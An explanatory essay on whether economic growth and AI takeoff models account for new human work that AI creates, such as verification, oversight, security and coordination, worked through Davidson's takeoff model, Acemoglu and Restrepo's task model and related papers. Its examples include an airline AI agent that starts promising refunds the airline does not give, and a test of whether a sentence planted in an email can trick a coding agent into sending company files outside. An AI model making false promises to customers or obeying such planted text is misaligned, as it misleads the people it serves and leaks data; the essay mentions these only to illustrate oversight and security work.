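# Do AI takeoff and growth models count the new work that AI creates?

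## What growth and takeoff models count as work

Economists and AI researchers build mathematical models to forecast how fast artificial intelligence will change the economy. Most of these models divide work into tasks, assign each task to people or machines, and calculate how output changes as machines take over more tasks. But using AI also creates work. Someone has to check what it produces, monitor how it behaves, keep its systems secure, and coordinate AI agents (programs that carry out a job on their own). A model that leaves this work out will forecast too much growth too soon if the work is large and only people can do it, but the omission matters little if the work is small or AI can do it too.

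A growth model describes how economic output changes over time. The most discussed result is explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In some models, output becomes infinite at a finite date. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines the term by a practical threshold, a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level.

A takeoff model estimates the time between two levels of AI capability. The best-known example is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. It measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Its examples of tasks include proofreading a document and checking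 a maths proof, so the model counts some checking from the start, at the value it had when people wrote nearly everything. AI could "readily" automate a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and take less than a year. That definition covers the effort of setting AI up but doesn't include ongoing hours of checking afterwards.

Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast AI changes the world, and describes a case in which regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks spread the changes to the world over decades. Much of the work AI creates arises during that delay, when AI can do a job but nobody can yet vouch for the result. This work can also slow improvement in AI's capabilities, because AI companies have to check and supervise the AI that does their own research.

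### Tasks and the formula that combines them

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the standard task-based model. It divides a list of tasks into automated tasks, which machines and people can do in any mix, and the rest, which only people can do. As AI improves, more of the tasks become automated. Workers who lose a task to machines move to the remaining human-only tasks, so each time the human-only share of the list halves, the same workforce can put twice as much labour into each of those tasks.

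A formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, then turns the separate tasks into total output:

Y = (w₁X₁^ρ + w₂X₂^ρ + … + wₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, X₁ is how much of the first task gets done, and w₁ is that task's weight; the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The substitution parameter, ρ, expresses the same information in a form that suits the algebra. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is essential, so if any one X falls to zero, total output does too, however large the others are. The lower σ is, the more negative ρ becomes and the stronger the bottlenecks. The second equation can be rearranged to σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −0.5 gives a σ of 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

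*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, gives a worked example with ρ = −0.5 and workers spread evenly over the tasks. Unlimited labour on a third of the tasks then multiplies output by only 2.25. Those tasks drop out of the formula because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, which leaves two thirds raised to the power −2, or 2.25. The other two thirds of the tasks are weak links, essential tasks that limit total output.

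In that example, the displaced workers stay where they were. Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the calculation moves them to the remaining tasks, and the gain rises to about 3.4 times. (GATE users can choose between workers who move freely, the default, and workers who never move.) The difference between 2.25 and 3.4 is what the freed workers contribute. If they instead spent all their hours checking the machines' output, they would have no time for the remaining tasks, and the gain would return to 2.25. A model with a closed list of tasks and no checking assigns every freed hour to the remaining tasks.

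The same kind of formula can describe research as well as the wider economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three such formulas in Davidson's model, for goods and services, computer hardware research and software research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this kind of formula to AI research alone. Models can therefore leave out checking and supervision both in the wider economy and in the laboratories that improve AI.

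### Four kinds of AI-created work

Verification means checking whether AI output is correct and fit for use. One example is a lawyer looking up every case cited in a chatbot's draft brief.

Oversight means watching and directing how AI systems behave, as opposed to checking a single output. For example, an airline manager reads a week of conversations between customers and the company's AI agent, notices that the agent has started promising refunds the airline does not give, and changes its instructions.

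Security work protects AI systems and whatever they can access from attack and misuse. For example, a technician decides which company files a coding agent may open, then tests whether a sentence planted in an email can trick the agent into sending them outside the company.

Coordination is the work of dividing a job among many agents and combining their results. For example, a team leader splits a project among twenty agents and reconciles the two versions when two of them have rewritten the same page.

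People did all of these things before AI, as editors, auditors, guards and managers, so only the work that exists because of AI counts as AI-created. If a senior lawyer used to spend an hour reviewing a junior's draft and now spends an hour reviewing a chatbot's, AI has created no work. If the chatbot produces five drafts where the junior wrote one, and each takes an hour to review, AI has created four hours of work.

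### Where a model could hold this work

The most visible way for a model to count new work is to add tasks, such as checking AI output, that enter the economy after the model's starting date. Many models rule this out by fixing the list of tasks. Trammell and Korinek write that the standard framework "treats the task space as fixed", and they cite web developers and data scientists as evidence that the real list keeps growing. They warn that extrapolating from the tasks in today's occupational catalogues may substantially underestimate how far off transformative AI is. *GATE* also acknowledges that new tasks could appear during automation, but keeps a static list for simplicity. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) fixes the list to test whether AI could pay for broad public transfers even if no new tasks emerged. When σ is below 1, adding a task gives displaced workers something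 to do, but it also adds another task that production can't do without.

A modeller can also assume that each automated task still takes some human time. In the standard version, machine work needs no human time. A different version might require six minutes of human checking for every hour of machine work, so ten times as much machine work would need ten times as much checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) ties machine work to human time in this way. It holds that verification "remains tethered to human attention, incentives, and institutional capacity".

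Erdil and Besiroglu use a rougher method. They treat tasks where AI is too unreliable to work without human supervision as tasks it cannot do. If 25% of tasks stay with people for this reason and σ is about one third, they find it quite plausible that explosive growth would not happen. Under their formula, even unlimited machine work on the other 75% would then raise output only eightfold, compared with 64-fold if σ were 0.67. They consider both assumptions pessimistic and think the objection as a whole is unlikely to block explosive growth. Their method captures the bottleneck but measures the amount of work poorly, because it uses a fixed share of tasks. Supervising a task can take far less time than doing it, and that time can rise as AI produces more.

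A modeller who expects a great deal of checking could also account for it by choosing a lower σ, so that abundant AI labour adds less to output. But σ counts this work only if the modeller chose its value with the work in mind, and the usual values come from estimates of how well capital substitutes for labour in whole economies. Tadepalli notes that calibrated models of AI-driven growth draw on such estimates to put σ between 0.5 and 0.67. GATE's default σ is about 0.61 (ρ = −0.65), which is the midpoint, measured in ρ, between two estimates of σ, 0.45 and 0.87. Tadepalli uses GATE's value as the baseline.

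Those estimates may partly capture work of this kind, since earlier machines also needed inspectors, mechanics and safety officers, and economy-wide data would reflect them to some degree. But the derivation of GATE's default does not adjust for the possibility that AI needs more such work per unit of output than a lathe or a spreadsheet did. Lowering σ is also an imprecise way to account for this work, because it tightens every bottleneck on the list, including those between tasks that have nothing to do with AI.

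Models of research could also count new work implicitly, through the parallelization exponent λ, which measures how much progress rises as more researchers work at once. A λ below 1 means that duplication and coordination waste some of the effort. That value could include the work of coordinating thousands of AI researchers, but again only if whoever chose it had AI researchers in mind.

### Three questions to put to a model

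1. Is the task space fixed? If it is, AI-created work can enter only as human time attached to automated tasks or through a parameter. Where neither carries it, the model leaves it out, and the forecast rests on freed workers going back to the old tasks in full.

2. Who can do the new work? Trammell and Korinek argue that new tasks cannot protect human labour for ever. People have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and once machines can match all of them, machines can do any task a person could do, including tasks that did not exist before. On this view the new work delays the transition without preventing it. The same review also reports a conjecture by Korinek that people may remain in demand for a few roles after full automation, and one of them is human oversight as the final judge of values for AI. The answer may therefore differ between the four kinds of work. Machines can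 take over the checking of a calculation as soon as they are reliable enough, while people may want to keep the decision about what the machines should aim for, however capable the machines become.

3. Does the work grow with the amount of AI in use? Imagine that safe use of AI took 10,000 security specialists, whether the world ran a million AI agents or a trillion. Their share of all work would shrink towards nothing as the economy grew, and adding them to a model would barely move its forecast. Now imagine that every hundred hours of AI work called for one hour of human checking. A hundred million full-time checkers could then support the AI equivalent of ten billion full-time workers and no more. Past that point, further AI labour would add nothing usable until more people took up checking or each of them learned to check faster.

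## Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where new tasks are invented

The best-known growth model in which new tasks can be added comes from *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The model has two kinds of innovation: automation, which lets machines take over a task that people used to do, and invention, which adds a new task that people at first do better than machines. Workers keep their share of income only if invention keeps up with automation.

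### How the range of tasks moves

The model places tasks on a line, from the oldest to the newest. At any moment the economy uses only the stretch from N − 1 to N. Output combines those tasks with the same kind of formula as before, except that an integral replaces the sum because the tasks now form a continuous range:

Y = (∫ y(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), for i from N − 1 to N

Here y(i) is how much of task i gets done. A second number, I, marks how far automation has reached. Leaving out the materials that the full version adds to each task, the amount done is:

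y(i) = k(i) + γ(i)·l(i) for tasks up to I

y(i) = γ(i)·l(i) for tasks above I

Here k(i) and l(i) are the capital and labour used in task i, and γ(i) is how much one worker gets done compared with one unit of capital. γ(i) rises with i, so people's advantage is greatest in the newest tasks. If firms use machines for every task machines can do, capital does the tasks from N − 1 to I and people do those from I to N.

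Automation raises I, and inventing new tasks raises N. The range of tasks always has a length of one, so an old task drops out at the bottom whenever a new one enters at the top. New tasks can therefore keep entering the model, but the number of tasks never grows, and invention does not increase the number of weak links.

When σ equals 1, every task takes an equal share of spending, so the labour share of income is N − I. Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so people do 60% of the tasks and earn 60% of income. Automating another tenth of the range raises I to 0.5 and cuts the labour share to 50%. Inventing new tasks equal to a tenth of the range then raises N to 1.1. People now do the tasks from 0.5 to 1.1, and the labour share returns to 60%.

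Let a worker's productivity in task i be γ(i) = e^(Ai), where A measures how much better people are at newer tasks. If I and N both keep rising by Δ each year, output per worker grows steadily at the rate A × Δ. For example, if new tasks replace 2% of the range each year and A is 1, growth is 2% a year. Machines in this version never get better at a task they already do. Growth comes from people moving to tasks in which they produce more, while capital accumulates.

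### When automation runs ahead

If automation speeds up and invention does not, output still rises, because firms automate where it lowers their costs, but the labour share falls. Wages can rise or fall, since they equal output per worker multiplied by the labour share. In the example above, where the share dropped from 60% to 50%, wages fall unless output per worker rises by at least 20%. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace won't raise output that much. In the longer run, the higher return on capital attracts more investment, and the extra capital can lift wages above their old level even though the labour share stays lower.

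If I catches up with N, machines do every task. Output is then proportional to capital, labour's share of income is zero, and the growth rate depends on how much people save. The growth rate stays constant, so growth is permanent but not explosive.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the economy has a tendency to avoid this outcome. They give it a fixed number of scientists, S, who can work on either kind of innovation:

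dI/dt = a·S₁ and dN/dt = b·S₂, with S₁ + S₂ = S

The constants a and b measure how productive scientists are at each job, and steady growth requires a·S₁ to equal b·S₂. When automation gets ahead, labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces. Replacing the next worker then saves less money, while a new task that uses workers earns more, so scientists switch from automation to inventing new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this makes the steady path stable, unless capital is so cheap relative to wages in the long run that firms automate everything. In a short research brief, also called *The Race between man and machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), they add that nothing guarantees this force is powerful enough.

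AI could weaken this correction in two ways. First, research takes time, so a sudden jump in I could leave workers waiting years for N to follow. Second, the correction relies on people being better than machines at each new task when it first appears. If AI can do new tasks from the start, as Trammell and Korinek expect it eventually will, nobody has a reason to invent tasks for people, even when labour is cheap.

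### How invented tasks differ from checking

Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks behave differently from the work of checking and supervising AI. For example, researchers at a bank that uses AI to decide loan applications might develop a new kind of financial advice that customers will pay for. This is a new task in the model's sense. It came from research, the bank adopted it because it was profitable, and it adds to output. The bank might also have staff review the AI's loan decisions, but customers don't buy those reviews. The bank needs them because the AI is making the decisions, and twice as many applications would mean about twice as many reviews.

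In the model's equations, N does not depend on how much work machines do. If machine work doubled overnight, the model would add no human tasks, and if research stopped, N would stop rising no matter how much firms used AI. The work of checking what machines produce would grow with the amount of machine work, even if research stopped.

Checking and newly invented tasks also affect output differently. In the example with σ at 1 and a labour share of 60%, moving a tenth of all workers from production into checking multiplies output by 0.9^0.6, a loss of about 6%. That loss could be worth accepting if the AI's unchecked output were useless, but it must be subtracted from the gain from automation. Moving the same workers into newly invented tasks would raise output.

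The two kinds of work can still look alike in labour statistics. Checkers earn wages too, so a country that employs many of them may have a high labour share and many new jobs while growing more slowly than Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts.

### New job titles since 1940

The best evidence that new work appears on a large scale comes from census records. Americans describe their jobs on the census in their own words, and clerks match the answers to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When a title missing from the index keeps turning up, Census Bureau managers decide whether to add it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1940 to 2018, using software and extensive manual review, to find titles that described new work. They excluded rewordings such as "software applications developer", because "software developer" was already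 in the index.

Roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't publish the number of people under each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 30% of an occupation's titles were new, 30% of its workers held them. When they tested this against the complete 1940 census, where people's original answers survive, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than one for one.

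If 40% of employment was still in old titles after 78 years, new titles replaced old ones at a little over 1% a year. That suggests the long-run pace of invention is slow compared with the pace of AI automation in many forecasts. The index also can't show whether invention outpaced automation, because the Census Bureau rarely deletes obsolete titles.

Autor and colleagues then asked which technologies produce new work. They compared the text of every US utility patent issued from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of what it produces and one of the tasks its workers perform. A patent that resembles the description of what an occupation produces is likely to augment the occupation by improving or extending its output. For example, they matched a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to the occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent that resembles the description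 of tasks is likely to automate the occupation's work, like a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine, which they matched to mail handlers.

Occupations exposed to more augmenting patents gained more new job titles, and their employment grew. Automating patents did not lead to new titles, and employment shrank in the occupations exposed to them. The pattern held when the researchers used only the variation that came from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, which supports a causal reading. They also found signs that automation has cut demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not raised it any more strongly than before.

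The finding about automation may be weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that AI will create a lot of human work as a by-product. The test looks for new titles within the occupation that a patent affects, but the work of looking after a machine may belong to a different one. For example, a robot that replaces packers needs a technician. The index has added such jobs, including "automatic welding machine operator" in 1940, "controller, remotely piloted vehicle" in 1980 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The 60% therefore mixes invented tasks that raised output with work that exists only because earlier machines needed tending or protecting, and no one has separated the two.

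The record also stops before chatbots came into wide use, and it tends to add new titles late. The typical new title entered the index around the time it was most common in books, and "artificial intelligence specialist" was added only in 2000, decades after the field began. Titles for people who check or supervise AI would probably take years to appear.

In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo published the most direct estimate of how quickly new tasks appear compared with automation. According to the summary in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. The balance that the 2018 model treats as normal had therefore broken down before modern AI arrived.

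### New tasks that do harm

Acemoglu raised a further problem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (circulated in 2024, published in a journal in 2025). Some of the new tasks that AI makes possible may have negative social value. Using AI to break into computer systems is a new task, and so is defending against those attacks. The attacker and the defender may both earn money, but everyone else is worse off than if neither task existed.

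Because of this, new tasks don't necessarily make people more prosperous. If households or governments pay for protection from AI-driven attacks, GDP counts the spending like any other purchase, even though the protection only restores some of the safety they had before. When a company uses its own staff for this work, they have less time to produce other things. Security work can therefore raise measured output or lower measured productivity, depending on who pays for it, and GDP doesn't measure the harm in either case.

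Defence work also differs from the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model because AI creates it. Cheaper AI makes attacks cheaper, and more attacks require more defence. A model that adds this work to N as a useful invention counts a welfare loss as a gain, even if it gets the number of jobs right.

### A simulation in which AI helps create tasks

Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, built a simulation in the same tradition and included tasks that AI itself brought about, such as prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems) and producing artificial data to train them. The range of tasks runs from 0 to M. M starts at 1 and grows according to:

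dM/dt = χ·A^ξ·R^α·M^φ

In this equation, A is how effectively AI helps research, R is the number of researchers, and χ sets the overall speed. The exponents set how much each factor matters. Old tasks never drop out, so the list of tasks gets longer, unlike in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

Automation also speeds up the creation of new tasks, because AI becomes more effective at research as machines take over more of production, but the effect is weak. At the simulation's standard settings, raising the automated part of the range from 0.2 to 0.6 speeds up task creation by about 20%. If each unit of AI output took a fixed amount of time to check, the work of checking would grow much faster than that.

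In Tritsaris's algebra, adding tasks raises output as long as each added task produces something. In the simulations, however, spreading a fixed supply of capital and labour over more tasks lowered output when combined with the cost of changing existing automated systems. None of the main scenarios switches on task creation alone, so its separate effect is hard to judge. The labour share rose slightly as tasks were added, but across 500 further runs it depended mostly on capital per worker. The standard value of σ is 2, so no task is a weak link.

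Prompt engineering enters this model as one more productive task. Verification enters separately, as a drag on knowledge:

dK/dt = (new ideas) − κ·K^θ

K is the stock of knowledge here, not capital, and κ sets the burden of generating and validating ideas, which includes peer review, prototypes and regulatory compliance. At the standard settings, the burden grows faster than the flow of new ideas, so knowledge eventually stops growing, and so does output.

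With the other settings held fixed, doubling κ lowers the final stock of knowledge by 37% and final output by about 13%, while doubling AI's effectiveness at research raises final output by only about 6%. But validation in the model is a loss of knowledge that uses no working hours, and AI never gets better at it. The model therefore includes validation as a limit on research but leaves out the jobs it would create and the possibility of automating them.

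### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They use a task-based model with σ at 0.5 to estimate how different assumptions about AI would affect the US economy by 2030, and assign no probabilities to the results. In the model, AI either helps a worker with a task or does it outright. The model represents new tasks with the reinstatement ratio, the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates.

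| Scenario for 2030 | Share of human work AI affects | Part of that automated | New tasks per automated task | GDP compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 50% | 0.5 | +1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 75% | 0.25 | +8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 30% | 90% | 0 | +32.4% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario's ratio of 0.5 matches the estimate for 1987 to 2017, and its GDP gain is only slightly larger than Acemoglu's own estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The extreme scenario makes the strong assumption that people get no new tasks, while 27% of the work they did in 2024 is automated. New job titles appearing at their average pace since 1940 would cover about 7% of employment over the same six years, or roughly one new task for every four automated. This comparison is rough because titles and tasks are different units, but even the old pace of invention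 would put the ratio above zero.

The scenarios change several assumptions at once, so the table can't show what the new tasks do by themselves. Solving the model's equations for the extreme scenario isolates their effect, if workers can change jobs instantly:

- With no new tasks, GDP is 43% above its path without AI, wages are 6.5% higher and the labour share is 45%.
- With one new task for every two automated, GDP is 26% higher, wages are 16.5% higher and the labour share is 55%.

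In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks make workers better off but lower output, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model they raise it. Output falls because people are no more productive in the new tasks than in the ones they already do. People also keep work that machines would otherwise have done, so firms invest in less capital. The new tasks resemble AI-created work in one respect, because they appear in proportion to automation. But Korinek and colleagues specify that reinstatement "adds no separate variety or weak-link term to output". Each new human task replaces an old machine task, as in the 2018 model, whereas a checking task would be added to the task it checks.

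Checking is more likely to show up in the productivity gain on each task that AI affects. Korinek and colleagues start this gain at between 35% and 57%, based on field trials and leading firms. Estimates from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude put it at about fivefold. The authors do not say why the two differ so much, but time spent checking and correcting could plausibly explain part of the gap. A trial that measures finished work includes that time, while a conversation doesn't show what the user did with the answer afterwards.

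Forecasts are sensitive to this number. In the substantial scenario, a job that used to take an hour of labour takes the equivalent of about 38 minutes with AI. If the trials had missed six minutes of checking, it would take 44 minutes, and the gain in the economy's overall productivity would fall by nearly a third, from about 3.2% to 2.2%.

In the extreme scenario, by contrast, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects by 2030, which narrows the gap between the trials and the conversations. If checking causes much of that gap, the scenario assumes that within four years people will need to do much less checking per task, or that AI will do it for them.

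## Davidson's takeoff model of 2023, with a fixed list of tasks

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model starts with a complete list of tasks and forecasts how quickly AI will become able to do all of them. It has no counterpart to the scientists who invent new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. AI also speeds up the research that improves AI, so time that researchers spend checking or supervising AI delays the next improvement and those that would have followed from it.

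### How the loop works

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power, so software that is twice as efficient has the same effect as twice as many chips. The model assumes that, with enough computing power, the methods of 2020 could have trained an AI that can do every cognitive task.

In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson guesses that full automation would take a training run of 10^36 FLOP (arithmetic operations) with 2020 methods, about 300 billion times the largest run up to then. An AI that can do 20% of tasks would need 10^32 FLOP. Davidson calls the ratio between the two, 10,000, the effective FLOP gap and considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

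The simulation repeats four steps:

1. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run by multiplying the efficiency of the software, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the number of dollars developers spend.
2. A fixed curve converts that figure into the share of tasks AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks if there are enough chips to run it, and the people who used to do them move at once to the tasks that remain.
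4. Output rises in the economy and in research on chips and software. A richer economy pays for larger training runs, and faster research makes each dollar go further.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, present these effects as loops that all begin and end with better AI.

Spending follows existing trends until AI can do about 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up" to what AI could earn. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. Human effort and equipment in chip research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, a rate based partly on American defence and space research after the Second World War. Davidson does not derive any of this from what firms would find profitable, which Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025 tries to do.

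The gain from automation has two parts. If AI does a share x of the tasks, and does as much of each as people used to, the freed workers raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Automating half the tasks therefore doubles output. But AI can also do far more of each task than people ever did. With unlimited AI labour, the gain rises to:

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks then raises output up to eightfold, with a factor of two from the freed workers and a factor of four from abundant AI labour. The same formula applies to research, but the boost there fades because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

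The full model also contains tasks that only physical equipment can do. Even unlimited AI that could do every cognitive task would raise GDP only about sixfold until people built more equipment. The chips needed to run experiments limit software research in the same way. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* adds that the size of the workforce and the economy's general productivity follow paths set outside the model, so AI cannot change either.

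### Where checking and supervision would fit

The *Takeoff speeds report* fixes the weights on tasks at their 2020 values, so it barely counts work that AI creates. Supervising AI agents, for example, was worth almost nothing in 2020, so its weight would be close to zero. AI could therefore reach "100% of cognitive tasks" while people still did all the supervising. In Davidson's formula, the remaining human tasks can become more valuable as AI makes the others abundant, but only if they were on the original list.

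In Davidson's model, a task does not count as one AI can "readily" do if setting AI up for it would take more than a year. If it is hard to fit AI into part of a job, AI may not pass the 20% mark until it is almost good enough to do whole jobs. Takeoff then starts later and is shorter. Davidson gives this as a reason to assume a smaller gap, so in this model a lot of integration work makes takeoff look faster, even though it delays AI's effects on the economy.

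*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* doubts that a smaller gap can stand in for such delays. Progress can keep accelerating without limit only if the time between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. For example, if people needed at least a week to test each new version of an AI before relying on it, useful new versions could not follow one another daily. A smaller gap shortens takeoff but sets no minimum time of this kind. The review asks Davidson either to argue that the delays would vanish or to put them into the model.

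Davidson's adjustments for differences between AI and human workers all favour AI. In research, AI gets a factor of 10 for thinking faster, 3 for never resting and 2 for better motivation, which multiply to 60. The factor of 10 partly reflects easier coordination, because one AI that thinks for the equivalent of 1,000 years duplicates less work than 1,000 people who each think for a year. In the production of goods and services, the combined factor is 6. Davidson subtracts nothing for the people who would have to supervise the AI.

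Reducing these factors would represent supervision poorly anyway. They determine how much computing power an AI worker needs, and the model rarely runs short of computing power for running AI workers. Supervision takes human hours, which are scarce in the model until AI can do everything.

### Takeoff with and without AI's help

Davidson ran each scenario twice, once with AI speeding up research and economic growth and once without. The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation of tasks in the general economy.

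| Scenario | With AI's help | Without AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

The "aggressive" settings favour a fast takeoff and the "conservative" ones a slow takeoff. Davidson concludes that AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast overall, although the ratio in the table ranges from 1.7 to 4.5.

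The right-hand column also shows how much AI-created work could matter. If checking and supervision used up everything AI contributed, the medium scenario would take 14 years instead of five. It should not take much longer than that, because developers would stop using AI in research if it took more time than it saved.

A toy version of the loop in Davidson's summary gives estimates of the effect of less extreme amounts of checking. It counts only the benefit from freed workers, so research runs at a speed of 1/(1 − x), which alone makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast. If freed researchers spend half of their freed time checking AI's work, the speed falls to (1 − x/2)/(1 − x) and takeoff lasts about a third longer. In the medium scenario, that would add a little over a year and a half. If they spent a quarter of their freed time checking, takeoff would last about 14% longer.

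These takeoff times are results from 2023, not current forecasts. Davidson assumed that AI at the time could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. In the Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 random combinations of settings, the median date for reaching 20% of tasks was 2038. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed difficulty of full automation. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 40% if full automation took about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. An editor's note on Davidson's summary says that some of its content may be outdated.

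Newer models estimate AI's help with research differently. The *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at almost everything. Its forecast for fully automated coding is three to five years later than the previous model's, and a significant reason is a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before it can do all the coding. Davidson modelled AI-driven research again in 2026, with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek.

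Davidson's personal forecast in 2023 allowed for some of the work missing from the model. According to the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations because of delays in using AI in research, moving workers to new jobs and gathering data. This adjustment covered "standard processes of testing and iterative deployment" but no deliberate slowdown for safety. Davidson therefore treated testing as a delay, estimated by judgement, that takes no workers away from other tasks.

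Davidson expected only short delays within AI research, because laboratories' internal tools face less regulation and no distrustful customers. That is a good reason to expect laboratories to adopt AI quickly, but a weaker reason to expect them to spend little time checking its results, since an AI's mistake in an experiment can mislead its developers even if no customer sees it.

### Davidson's answer to the objection about new tasks

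Davidson's report discusses new tasks as the second of five objections to measuring AI by the percentage of tasks it can do. If new kinds of work keep appearing, an AI that can do everything people did in 2020 may not be able to do everything people do when that AI arrives. Davidson grants that the objection "has some force".

The reply is that a new task is often an old task with a new use. For example, a person who reviews AI-written contracts uses the same skills as someone who reviewed contracts in 2020. If AI cannot do this reviewing, it is already among the model's remaining human tasks, which become more valuable as AI takes over the rest. Anyone who expects many important new tasks that AI cannot do should lower ρ, so that abundant AI labour adds less to output, and raise the computing power needed for full automation enough to cover the new tasks too.

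Davidson likes this reply but worries that a fixed list is a "misleading ontology" and could cause other problems. The objection also leaves Davidson less confident that the percentage of tasks AI can do is a useful measure.

#### Lowering ρ

Lowering ρ tightens bottlenecks, but it doesn't reduce the number of workers on the remaining tasks. As ρ falls, the exponent in the formula for the gain approaches 1, so the gain approaches 1/(1 − x), which is the contribution of the freed workers. Automating half the tasks therefore still doubles output, however low ρ goes. If the freed workers have become checkers, some or all of their contribution is missing.

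To see how much this matters, suppose that AI labour is free and unlimited, but a person must spend six minutes checking each amount of AI work that would take a person an hour. People divide their time between checking and the remaining tasks to produce as much as possible. The table uses Davidson's ρ of −0.5 and, like the formula, leaves out physical equipment. Its last column gives the ρ that would produce the same gain in a model without checking.

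| Share of tasks automated | Gain without checking | Gain with checking | Equivalent ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.95 times | 1.4 times | −1.9 |
| 50% | 8 times | 2.5 times | −2.9 |
| 75% | 64 times | 4.7 times | −8.9 |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 7.2 times | none |

No single value of ρ works throughout takeoff. The value that fits when AI can do 20% of the tasks is far too high at 75%, and no value is low enough at 90%. By then about four in five people are checking AI's work, whereas Davidson's model would have everyone working on the last tenth of the tasks, which is enough to raise output tenfold. Once AI can do every task on the list, ρ has no effect, but human checking would still limit the gain to tenfold.

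The result is very different if checking gets quicker. If checking an hour's worth of work takes 36 seconds, output at 90% automation would be 39 times its original level, and setting ρ to −1.7 would give the same output. Lowering ρ is therefore a reasonable approximation early in takeoff, or if checking takes very little human time. The approximation fails if checking is still slow when AI can do nearly everything, which is also when the model predicts the largest gains.

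Davidson next considers the objection that AI will make entirely new ways of working possible, and answers that the model can represent them with a higher ρ. But a new way of working can also create more checking. An engineering firm might have AI draft a hundred designs for a bridge where its staff used to draw one, and then need engineers to find the safe ones. Davidson gives no method for weighing the extra designs, which are a reason to raise ρ, against the extra reviewing, which is a reason to lower it.

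#### Raising the requirement for full automation

Under Davidson's other change, AI eventually learns to do the new work, given enough computing power. This is a reasonable way to represent the view that AI will soon check and supervise itself. If checking needs no abilities beyond those that AI already needs for the other tasks, it would not raise the amount of computing power required.

If the new tasks are harder than the old ones, however, the requirement for full automation depends on how long takeoff lasts. After a one-year takeoff, the original list would still be nearly complete. Over 20 years, people might add a lot of work to it, and AI would need more training to cover everything. The forecaster would therefore have to know the length of takeoff before running the model that is meant to forecast it.

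AI-created work makes the requirement harder to estimate, because the amount of that work depends on how people use AI. To include the supervision of coding agents, for instance, a forecaster in 2023 would have had to guess how many agents firms would run and how often the agents would make mistakes. The requirement would no longer be a fixed property of the technology, and the model has no equation for how it changes. Davidson also chose the model's other equations to fit the original meaning of the requirement, so they may not hold for the new one.

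Changing the requirement for full automation also changes the lower part of the model's curve from computing power to tasks, because that requirement and the size of the gap determine the whole curve. Measured in factors of ten, the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% is half the distance from 20% to 100%. Suppose hard new tasks raise the requirement a thousandfold, to 10^39, while 20% of tasks still need 10^32. The distance from 20% to 100% grows from four factors of ten to seven, so the distance from about 1% to 20% grows from two to three and a half.

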